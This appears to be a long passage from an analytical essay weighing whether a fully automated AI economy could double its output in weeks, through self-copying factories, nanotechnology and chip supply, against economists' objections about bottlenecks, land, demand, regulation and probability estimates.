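Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of capital with a poor learning curve could slow all the rest if nothing could replace it. If production needs every kind of equipment in fixed proportions and a tenth of today's capital never gets cheaper, a doubling time that starts at a year can never fall below 1.2 months. On the same assumption about proportions, if a fifth of the capital needs ten doublings to halve in cost and the rest needs three, the doubling time reaches a month after 17 doublings, instead of the 11 it would take if all the capital needed three.

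Falling costs do not always mean faster reproduction. Manufacturers have often cut costs by using less labour, which would barely help an economy where labour is already cheap. American industry has done this since 1947 by adding machinery, which slows reproduction. Firms in an automated economy would have a much stronger reason to save equipment, so the next decades of learning could reduce the machinery they need.

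The best reply to these objections is that new products start at the beginning of their own learning curves. An economy that replaced glass solar panels with plastic film could double film production many times before it ran out of land. AI researchers might also find improvements faster than factories normally do. But in the series above, costs have to halve during the last three doublings, which take less than five months, and some durability tests would take longer than that.

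### Smaller machines

A cutting tool that moves at ten centimetres a second crosses a ten-centimetre part in one second and a two-centimetre part in a fifth of a second. If every machine in a workshop shrinks to a fifth of its size and its tools keep moving at the same speed, the workshop should be able to copy itself in about a fifth of the time.

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman used this rule to design a miniature machine shop he calls an Autofac. It is a metal shed one metre on each side that weighs 50 kilograms and contains robot arms and machine tools. He modelled it on an ordinary shop that weighs 6,250 kilograms.

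He estimates that one machinist would take about a year to build all the equipment in the ordinary shop. To get this figure, he subtracted the cost of steel from the price of the machines and treated the rest as wages. That should overstate the labour, because the price also covers marketing and profit. A professional machinist he asked gave a similar answer. Feynman then made three adjustments:

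1 year × 1/5 (smaller size) × 1/4 (no breaks or sleep) × 2 (clumsier than a person) = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

Without the smaller size, the doubling time would be six months, which is within Binder's range for existing methods. The miniature machines would be too small for most jobs, but Feynman points out that they could build larger ones. Since larger machines take longer to copy, he would let the small ones multiply first and scale up only at the end.

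The five-week doubling time does not include making everything the Autofac needs. By weight, its inputs are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including copper wire, grinding wheels and all the electronics. Feynman calls this last 2%, about a kilogram per copy, a "starter pack". He imagines a thousand Autofacs after one year and a billion after three. Other factories would have to supply the billion starter packs, about half of them in the final five weeks, so the electronics industry would have to grow as fast as the Autofacs.

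Some equipment also works badly when small. Feynman notes that small machines need proportionally larger electric motors, and that small ovens lose heat too quickly. For the same reason, he guesses that a steelworks would have to melt at least a cubic metre of metal at a time. One such steelworks could supply 15,000 Autofacs, but their small size would not make it any faster.

Binder's figures would let steelmaking on its own double in about two weeks, so steel is probably not the main difficulty. Electricity is harder to supply, because each Autofac uses three kilowatts continuously, and power sources that take a year to generate the energy used to build them cannot double in less than eight months. Feynman suggested that the Autofacs build wind turbines, but he had not worked out what tools and materials they would need.

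Readers of the post raised practical objections. One had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its robotic cells often ran unattended for more than six hours, but some still needed frequent attention. Another reader argued that industry has good reasons for using plastic and carbide, and that replacing them with steel would make the Autofac less efficient than ordinary industry. Feynman aims to shorten the copying time, so some inefficiency may be worth accepting. He also expects the project to take many years.

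His estimate is good evidence that metalworking could double in weeks if robots became as capable as machinists. It covers some of the parts missing from Hanson's 3D printer example, because a machine shop can make motors and gears as well as plastic parts, but neither the shop nor the printer can make its own electronics.

### Factories designed to copy themselves

Other engineers have tried to design systems that make everything they need. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982) presents a 1980 NASA study of a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. The factory would start from a 100-ton "seed" containing robots to dig up soil, a chemical plant to separate the soil into useful materials, and workshops to turn these into parts. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts of power.

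The team chose one year as a trial value for the time the factory would take to copy itself, and estimated what machinery a seed would need to make 100 tons of its own components in that time (Freitas and Zachary 1981). Freitas and Zachary call the numbers crude estimates.

They also show how cooperation would speed up growth. If one factory takes a year to build the second, two working together take half a year to build the third, and three take a third of a year to build the fourth. The time needed to reach N factories is then roughly

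1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years

This sum grows like the natural logarithm of N, so each doubling eventually takes 0.693 years, or just over eight months. After ten years the factories could produce about a million tons a year.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists copying times for other designs. The table adds the Autofac.

| Design | Mass | Time to make a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's space probe | 443 tons | 54 years |
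| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 year |
| Auxons, proposed by Lackner and Wendt | about 20 kg | 4.6 months |
| Autofac | 50 kg | 5 weeks |
| Replicators built with nanotechnology | microscopic | about 17 minutes |

None of these systems exists. The few self-copying machines people have built are much simpler, such as a LEGO robot that assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts. Such a demonstration can mean little. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that could reproduce very easily because it only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot.

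The Japanese company Fanuc came closer to an industrial example in 1981, when it opened a $38 million plant in which robots made other robots with very few people present. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Fanuc expected $70 million of output in the first year. If all of that output had been new plant of the same kind, the factory could have doubled in about four and a half months. But this estimate leaves out what Fanuc bought from other companies, and the plant made robots and electronic equipment, not whole factories. Fanuc planned to reach $300 million within five years, or one doubling every two to two and a half years, and that also depended on how many robots it could sell.

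### Making the chips

Engineers use the word closure for a system's ability to make all of its own parts. Ellery's *Are self replicating machines feasible* stresses that the system must also make every tool needed to produce those parts. Each added tool has parts of its own, which may require still more tools.

Freitas and Zachary give a condition for this process to end. Suppose making each kind of part requires, on average, λ new kinds. If λ is less than 1, each round of additions is smaller than the last, and the complete list is 1 ÷ (1 − λ) times as long as the original. At λ = 0.5 the list doubles, and at λ = 0.9 it grows tenfold. If λ is 1 or more, the list never ends. The world economy makes all its own machines, so closure is possible at that size. Nobody knows how much smaller a self-sufficient system could be.

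Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that a system could make 90% to 96% of its own mass and import the rest. Microelectronics were among the likely imports because they are light and hard to make. The NASA team aimed for 100% and included a chip plant. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the plant's estimated weight as seven tons and its power use as 20 kilowatts.

That plant would have made very modest computers by present standards. By Freitas and Zachary's figures, the whole seed needed about 34 gigabytes of memory, roughly a twentieth of what the processors in one of Binder's AI servers hold. The NASA estimate therefore gives little reason to think that seven tons of equipment could produce chips for digital minds. Simple chips might be enough to control an Autofac, as one reader of Feynman's post suggested, but Feynman's design gets its intelligence from a distant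 data centre, which would need advanced chips.

Shrinking a chip plant would probably save less time than shrinking a machine shop. A chip's layers are equally thin in a large plant and a small one, so depositing and etching them would take about as long. The lithography machines are a further problem, because the small system would have to make their mirrors and lasers.

*The AI industrial explosion, part 4* illustrates how even simple chips affect fast growth. Binder's solar grid needs silicon switches, which are much easier to make than processors. He estimates that building a fab for them would take as much energy as running it for 151 days, far more than the equivalent figure for an aluminium smelting cell. With monthly doubling, the average machine has been running for only 44 days, so building the fabs would use more than three times as much energy as running them. Binder also rejects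 silicon carbide, which today's designers would use for the switches, because its crystals grow too slowly.

Chips have the best learning curve in Davidson and Hadshar's table. If better designs and software cut the number of chips each mind needs, an economy could add digital workers faster than it added fabs. This could postpone the shortage, but once those savings ran out, an economy doubling every month would need its fabs to double every month too. No published design for a small self-copying factory shows how to build such fabs.

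### Flies, rats and algae

Animals show that complicated moving bodies with brains can multiply quickly. Davidson and Hadshar note that a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about seven days in warm conditions, and that a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, one pair would become 202 adults after eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Rats can double in about six weeks in good conditions, a growth rate of 6 a year.

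Davidson and Hadshar treat these figures as a rough guide to how fast robots might eventually multiply. They suggest that future replicators could follow instructions from AI systems and switch from copying themselves to building more complex machines. Fruit flies can't do this, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge, and are probably too weak and simple to rebuild an economy. Rats are a more cautious comparison, but they can't make industrial tools either.

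Both animals also eat food that other organisms have made. A rat population that doubled every six weeks would soon need its grain supply to double just as often, but the fields that feed it may grow much more slowly. The rats' doubling time doesn't account for that limit. An Autofac that receives finished electronics similarly depends on inputs made elsewhere.

Algae avoid this objection because they live on sunlight and simple nutrients. The fastest double every couple of hours. But as Binder points out, algae cannot generate electricity, send energy over long distances or hold a large, stable shape. An economy needs materials that can do these things, and smelting metal takes far more energy and equipment than growing a cell in water.

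Size accounts for much of the difference between algae and factories. Freitas and Merkle plotted copying times for 126 species and nine machines, most of them only proposed. They fitted the line

copying time in seconds = 17.8 million × (mass in kilograms)^(1/4)

On this line, something that copied itself in a month would weigh about half a gram. The line is much too rough to show whether a factory could copy itself that fast. NASA's lunar factory would be about ten times as fast as the line predicts for its mass, and a factor of ten is nearly the difference between a year and a month.

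### Machines the size of molecules

The fastest proposals take miniaturisation to its limit, the molecular nanotechnology that Yudkowsky mentioned in reply to Caplan. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes one way to get there, suggested by the physicist Richard Feynman. An operator would direct a machine shop to build a copy of itself a quarter of the size, then use the copy to build a still smaller one. Ten steps would shrink a metre to a micrometre.

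Living cells show that molecular machines can work. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online companion to a book about AI, cites kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside nerve cells and takes up to 200 steps a second. Each step covers only a few millionths of a millimetre, so the high step rate does not mean kinesin could move much material a useful distance.

Freitas and Merkle expect nanotechnology to allow copying times of around 1,000 seconds. They calculate that capacity could grow a millionfold in about two and a half days, although that is only about 20 doublings, which would take less than six hours at that speed. Either figure is much faster than monthly doubling, but both depend on a general-purpose molecular factory being possible and on suppliers delivering its energy and raw materials just as quickly.

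Binder's energy calculation implies a limit on how fast such machines could make a whole economy grow. The power supply would still take weeks to double if the machines had to store power overnight and send it across a country, because they would need batteries and long conductors like any other industry. He could not rule out energy production doubling in several days if the machines did all their work where they collected the sunlight.

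Nanotechnology provides the strongest physical argument for doubling in weeks, because the argument does not depend on how today's factories are laid out. It is also the technology furthest from anything engineers can build. Davidson and Hadshar place it after fully automated robot factories, although they allow that AI could develop it sooner. If it came after those factories, the first years of growth would depend on ordinary steelworks, power stations and fabs.

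## Arguments that doubling times stay at years or decades

For the economy to double in weeks, it would need technology that nobody has built. Many economists doubt that it will double even every few years, and some of their reasons are unrelated to chip factories or power stations.

### Who expects slower growth

Erdil and Besiroglu accept full automation but expect growth far slower than monthly doubling. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they said the economy might double in about a year after full automation. When Patel asked about a city of robot factories in the desert that grew by 10,000% a year, a doubling time of under two months, Erdil replied that chipmaking alone draws materials from all over the world, and that doubling or tripling its whole supply chain would be very hard.

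Besiroglu based the figure of a year on the H100, an AI chip that costs about $30,000 and performs roughly as many operations per second as a brain does in Carlsmith's central estimate. If the chip could do a job that pays $50,000 to $100,000 a year, it would earn back its price in four to seven months. Like Davidson and Hadshar's payback time for robots, this calculation uses current wages, which would fall once machines could do the work.

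Both men also expected full automation to arrive late. Erdil guessed 2045 for AI that could do every job a person can do remotely, and Besiroglu guessed somewhat earlier. Growth could still be very fast after a late start, so an objection might postpone growth without slowing it.

Samuel Hammond predicts in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time. He finds it hard to imagine the economy growing 30% a year for long, a rate that would double it in about 2.6 years.

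Other economists expect AI to change growth very little. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade. If that came to a tenth of a percentage point a year, an economy growing at 2% would double in 33 years instead of 35. Binder objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. Acemoglu is forecasting that AI will take over little work, so his estimate doesn't conflict with a doubling time of one year under full automation.

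### Tasks that only people can do

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have modelled an economy in which machines take over more and more tasks but some essential ones still need people. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, debated the model's implications with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection* (2023). Clancy used the model to explain why more automation need not mean faster growth.

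Suppose 100 people each do one of 100 essential tasks, and together they take a year to invent enough to raise output by 2%. If machines take over 50 tasks and the displaced people stay at home, the other 50 tasks still take a year. If the displaced people retrain, each remaining task has two people and the work takes six months.

Clancy then supposes that inventing gets harder, so that each task needs 1% more hours every year. If machines also take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%, even though machines eventually do most of the work. Clancy thinks this describes the twentieth century fairly well. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly workers and the clerks who did calculations by hand, yet American growth per person stayed near 2% a year.

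Binder uses the same arithmetic to claim that an economy could grow twentyfold if people still had to do one task in twenty. Beyond that point, output could grow only as fast as the human share of the work shrank (or the workforce grew). For output to keep doubling, engineers would have to automate half of the remaining human work in each doubling time, whether that was a year or a month.

The speed of growth therefore depends on how automation proceeds. Suppose that inventing doesn't get harder, and that machines take over one of the original hundred tasks each year instead of 1% of those that remain. Output would double after 50 years, again after another 25, and a third time after about 12 more. Growth would become explosive as machines took over the last tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* relies on this pattern, in which the last tasks to be automated are the ones that limit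 output.

Past automation looks more like Clancy's version. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each took over a small part of production and required costly changes around them, whereas AI developers can improve a system at many tasks at once by giving it more computing power. Clancy points out that a decade of enormous growth in AI computing had not raised economic growth by 2023. This is some evidence against a gradual acceleration, but it can't show what would happen if machines learned to do the remaining tasks.

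An economy may also be able to manage with less of what people do. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 nothing can replace a missing input. At higher values, producers or consumers can make do with more of something else. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far output could rise if machines supplied unlimited amounts of everything except the human tasks. Their result simplifies to

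largest possible multiple of output = (1 ÷ human share of tasks)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

The table shows the multiple for three human shares. Its first column of results is the strict case, in which every task is essential.

| Share of tasks only people can do | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 128 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 20 | 89 | 36,000 |

*Explosive growth from AI automation* treats it as pessimistic to assume that a quarter of tasks stay unautomated and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one-third. Output could still rise eightfold, or double three times, under those assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a share of 5% to 10% and a σ of about 0.7 more realistic for services that people would want only from other people.

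The right-hand column deserves little trust. Published estimates of σ for the US economy range from 0.45 to 0.87, but they measure how firms substitute machinery for labour after ordinary changes in price. They may not hold when one input grows thousands of times and another doesn't grow at all. The formula also gives only the maximum output, and how soon the economy could reach it depends on how long the machines take to build. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI did only nine times as much of each task as people do, output could rise at most tenfold.

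The same problem appears in prices as cost disease. Hammond's example is baristas, who earn $17.47 an hour plus tips in Washington, DC, while the average wage in India is two or three dollars. Baristas in Washington earn more because richer customers will pay for a person to pour their coffee, even though machines can already do it, and because employers have to compete with better-paid jobs. As machines make other goods cheaper, spending shifts towards such work.

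Clancy concludes that sectors with explosive progress could become a very small share of GDP. Erdil, in the interview with Patel, accepts this mechanism, known as cost disease, but asks which sectors it applies to, how large they are and how badly the rest of the economy needs them. Without such numbers, Besiroglu says, we can't tell from cost disease whether the economy would double every two years or every five.

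Binder answers that steel production can double even if babysitters are expensive. He is right about physical output, unless building machines requires the expensive human work. The sceptics have a much better case about GDP.

### Inputs that investment cannot multiply

In the AK model, output is exactly proportional to capital, K. Hammond objects that the result depends on this exact proportionality. If output is instead proportional to K^α, with α slightly below 1, each investment adds a little less than the one before, and growth eventually fades. If α is slightly above 1, output goes to infinity in a finite time. An input that investment can't increase, such as land, would push α below 1.

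Growth fades faster the further α is below 1. Ignoring depreciation, the growth rate is proportional to K^(α − 1). The table applies this to an economy that starts with a doubling time of 12 months.

| α | Doubling time after capital has grown tenfold | Doubling time after capital has grown a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.95 | 13 months | 17 months |
| 0.9 | 15 months | 2 years |
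| 0.7 | 2 years | 8 years |

Hammond is therefore right about the distant future, but an α slightly below 1 would hardly affect the first several doublings. In this kind of model, α is 1 minus the fixed input's share of costs. If land made up 5% of production costs, growth would slow only slightly by the time the economy was ten times as large.

This assumes that builders can use less land, for example by adding storeys. If they couldn't, growth would continue at full speed until the land ran out and then stop. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, which leaves room to expand about 67-fold. Growth of 30% a year would use that up in 16 years, yearly doubling in six years and monthly doubling in six months. They estimate that energy leaves room for more growth, about a thousandfold. They conclude that these limits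 would still allow explosive growth if the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. That seems fair for growth of 30% a year, but monthly doubling could only be brief.

Erdil and Besiroglu also make a purely historical estimate. World growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, the limit on how fast the human population can grow. A standard statistical rule gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up by a further factor of ten. For a roughly 180-fold speedup, which would cut Hanson's fifteen-year doubling time to one month, the same rule gives about 60%. Both estimates are weak because they rest on a single past bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu settle on a probability below 40%, partly because the switch from human to digital workers could cause explosive growth for some time even if such a bottleneck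 existed.

Hammond also argues that ideas are getting harder to find. He cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing steadily. *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses the same research to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, growth accelerates without end if the return on research plus the returns to scale on all the inputs that investment can increase is more than 1. The return on research is about 0.32 in Bloom's data, so the returns to scale have to exceed 0.68.

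Hammond doubts that returns to research would stay at 0.32 in an economy with vastly more researchers, and expects them to fall towards zero. Nobody can test this yet. Even if he is right, an economy could grow by building more of the machines it already has, and Binder's yearly doubling needs no research. Falling returns would matter much more for monthly doubling, which existing production methods can't deliver.

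Hammond argues that technology and institutions matter most in the long run, because they explain most of the difference between rich and poor countries. He cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. According to Philippon, that amount has changed only once in the United States in the past 130 years, around 1930, after factories and homes had adopted electricity.

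If productivity rises by the same amount each year, its percentage growth rate falls over time. Suppose productivity is 100 and AI raises the yearly increase from 2 points to 10. Growth rises from 2% to 10% at first, but after ten years productivity is 200 and a 10-point increase is only 5%. The first doubling takes 10 years, the second 20 and the third 40.

This forecast of doubling times measured in decades is coherent, and a long record supports it. But throughout that record the number of workers depended on births, so countries could grow richer per person only by getting more output from each worker. Productivity in this sense excludes growth from adding workers and machines together, which is the source of Binder's growth.

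Hammond also warns about adding workers, using the example of Qatar, where the supply of migrants is almost unlimited, so each extra one is worth little to employers. Extra digital workers would also be worth little if nobody built equipment for them. In China, equipment multiplied much faster than the workforce, and the economy sustained growth of about 10% a year. Besiroglu told Patel that automation should produce much faster growth than China's because workers and equipment would multiply at the same time. No country has tried this, so it remains a prediction of the models.

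### Buyers and savers

If the economy grew to a hundred times its size within a decade, there would have to be demand for what it produced. Hammond, in the essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, imagines a pizzeria that puts its profits into making pizza more efficiently. Eventually people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with making hamburgers. He also argues that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. The result would resemble the Chinese cities where developers built apartments that nobody moved into.

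A lot of demand is still unmet. Besiroglu notes that income averages about $10,000 a year per person worldwide, while some people happily spend millions. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, so a shortage of buyers wouldn't prevent the first few if the people who want the goods can pay for them. Beyond that, Besiroglu expects new products to matter more than larger quantities of old ones, as they did in the Industrial Revolution.

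The owners of an automated economy would also have reasons to keep building that don't depend on consumer demand. Governments might want weapons, and firms might want to stay larger than their rivals. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output for this reason. If two countries start equal and each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting all its output, one that does so will be about twice as large after two years as one that reinvests half. Whether rivalry would push investment that high is a political question that can't be settled with growth models.

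Consumption slows growth more predictably. In the AK model without depreciation, reinvesting half of output instead of all of it halves the growth rate. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods to consumers. This implies a doubling time of about ten months under full reinvestment, near the fast end of his range. At the slow end, the doubling time would rise from 14 months under full reinvestment to slightly more than two years if half were reinvested.

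Economists often model how much people would choose to save with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

growth rate = (fastest possible rate − impatience) ÷ η

Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as they get richer. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2. With one plausible combination of the two, Binder finds that the doubling time rises from 14 months to 2.2 years at emergency utilisation, and from nine months to 1.2 years if plants never stop.

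In Erdil and Besiroglu's growth formula from the first section, output grows by about 30% a year if each AI worker costs $15,000 and owners reinvest a fifth of output, a share that Western countries have managed in the past. Doubling output every year would require reinvesting 46% of it, and doubling every month would require five and a half times total output. Monthly doubling would therefore require cheaper AI workers or more productive equipment, however much owners saved.

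### Permits, regulation and slow adoption

In the debate in Clancy and Besiroglu, Clancy expects growth to be kept slow by "a billion little bottlenecks" rather than any single obstacle. Builders need planning permission and environmental assessments, drug companies must run clinical trials, and plumbers and engineers need licences. Crops take time to grow. An AI learning a trade that nobody has written down might learn no faster than an apprentice, because it has to wait for experience to accumulate. In politics, advertising and patent disputes, each side could use AI to cancel out the other's efforts.

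He imagines that governments and firms would clear these obstacles slowly, one by one. By the time they finished, the activities that AI helps least might make up much of the economy.

Many items on this list have little to do with making machines. Steel production doesn't depend on clinical trials, and an economy could double its factories while people still insisted on human judges. Planning permission and hands-on learning are more serious constraints, since every new plant and power line could involve both.

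Besiroglu thinks researchers could avoid much of the waiting by running experiments in parallel. For example, they could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of launching one, studying the failure and trying again a year later. Clancy calls replies of this kind speculative. They also become less convincing as growth speeds up, because a year-long experiment spans one doubling in an economy that doubles yearly but twelve in one that doubles monthly.

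As with grid connections, the effect of a permit depends on when builders have to wait for it. A three-year wait before they buy anything mainly delays the first projects. But if a finished power station sits idle for those three years, capital would have to be eight times as productive for the economy to double every year, so growth would be slower for as long as the permit rule lasts.

Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* summarises Binder's result as roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The claim is sound for the ordinary cost of regulation, because his 2017 data come from American firms that already pay to comply with safety and environmental rules. But the data don't cover new laws against AI or robots, and his later estimates assume that regulatory delays disappear, so the claim isn't sound for long delays or bans.

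The usual reply to the argument that regulation would slow growth is that jurisdictions compete. Binder argues that if one US state banned robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave robots up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base, because a two-year lead means four times the production when output doubles yearly. Even if the two countries agreed to a ban, every other country would be free to use robots. Erdil likewise expects countries to regulate AI differently, and those that allow it widely to pull ahead.

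History gives some support to the argument that regulation could slow AI-driven growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* recounts that from the 1780s to the 1840s, England forbade skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export key machines. People smuggled out both, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote the paper, think AI regulation would resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

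Rivalry between states can restrict the spread of technology as well as encourage it. A small country that welcomed robots would still need chips, turbines and machine tools from countries that might refuse to sell them. Governments can act quickly when they see a threat. For example, the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, days after its release.

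If the country began with 1% of world output and doubled its output every year, it would also need more than six and a half years to match today's world economy. Other governments could use that time to copy it or stop it. With monthly doubling, they would have less than seven months.

Besiroglu also argues that regulators would struggle to control AI because the cost of training a given system falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, the cost would fall ten-thousandfold in a decade, and hobbyists could train what only large companies can train now. This is a good argument about software, but it doesn't apply to steelworks and power lines because nobody can hide them.

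Erdil told Patel that regulation was the strongest objection he knew. Countries have jointly held back from some technologies, such as human cloning, although cloning promised much less money and military power than explosive growth does. He said a 10% to 20% chance that global coordination prevents explosive growth would not be an unreasonable estimate.

Slow adoption by firms is a weaker obstacle if AI systems can replace employees. Erdil points out that companies already know how to take on new employees, and that a recruit becomes productive within about six months even in a difficult job. Current AI tools spread more slowly because firms have to reorganise their work around them. As Binder says, a few years of such delay would postpone fast growth without preventing it.

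However, a long enough delay does lower the growth rate. If automation eventually raises output ten-thousandfold, a rise spread evenly over 80 years means growth of 12% a year and a doubling time of six years. Over 35 years, it means growth of 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible period, which would leave growth close to their threshold for "explosive".

### How likely fast growth is

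Binder's growth rates show what is possible, but they provide very little information about how likely such growth is, as Vasco Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*. A forecast also needs the probability that people will build a fully automated economy and let it grow.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* is closer to a forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections and rate how likely each is to prevent growth of 30% a year. "Unlikely" means 10% to 33%, and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%. The ratings are theirs, and the last column sorts the objections by main effect.

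| Objection | Rating | Main effect if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | Delays the start, or stops growth if restrictions last |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely | Lowers the growth rate or ends growth early |
| Automation proceeds slowly | Unlikely | Delays and spreads out growth |
| Firms can't trust AI to do as told | Unlikely | Keeps people in essential jobs |
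| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Lowers measured GDP only |
| Research proves harder than expected | Very unlikely | Prevents acceleration |
| People prefer goods and services from people | Very unlikely | Lowers GDP more than physical output |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of its own; a general reason for doubt |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | Ends growth eventually |

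If the nine objections were independent, these ratings would support explosive growth less strongly than they appear to. The chance that all nine fail would be between about 9% and 57%, depending on where in each range the true probability falls, or 24% using the middle of each range. Yet Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

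One defence of the higher figure is that the objections to it are correlated. If very capable AI is good at getting around one bottleneck, it is probably good at getting around others, and several objections depend on the same uncertain value of σ. This is reasonable, but it makes the estimate hard to check, because the estimate then depends on a general judgement about how much intelligence can achieve.

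Clancy gives explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance, while Besiroglu gives it 65% and ends their debate by calling anything from 25% to 75% reasonable. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's growth rate, or about 20% a year per person, for a decade or more. Clancy suspects that economic models are a poor guide to conditions so far outside experience, and that intelligence may be less powerful than its admirers think. He also expects many obstacles that nobody has listed, because only people who work in an industry know its details.

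All these probabilities concern growth of 20% or 30% a year. An economy that doubles every month grows about 32 times as fast as one growing 30% a year, and neither the review nor the debate gives a probability for growth that fast. Someone could accept Besiroglu's 65% and still think monthly doubling very unlikely.
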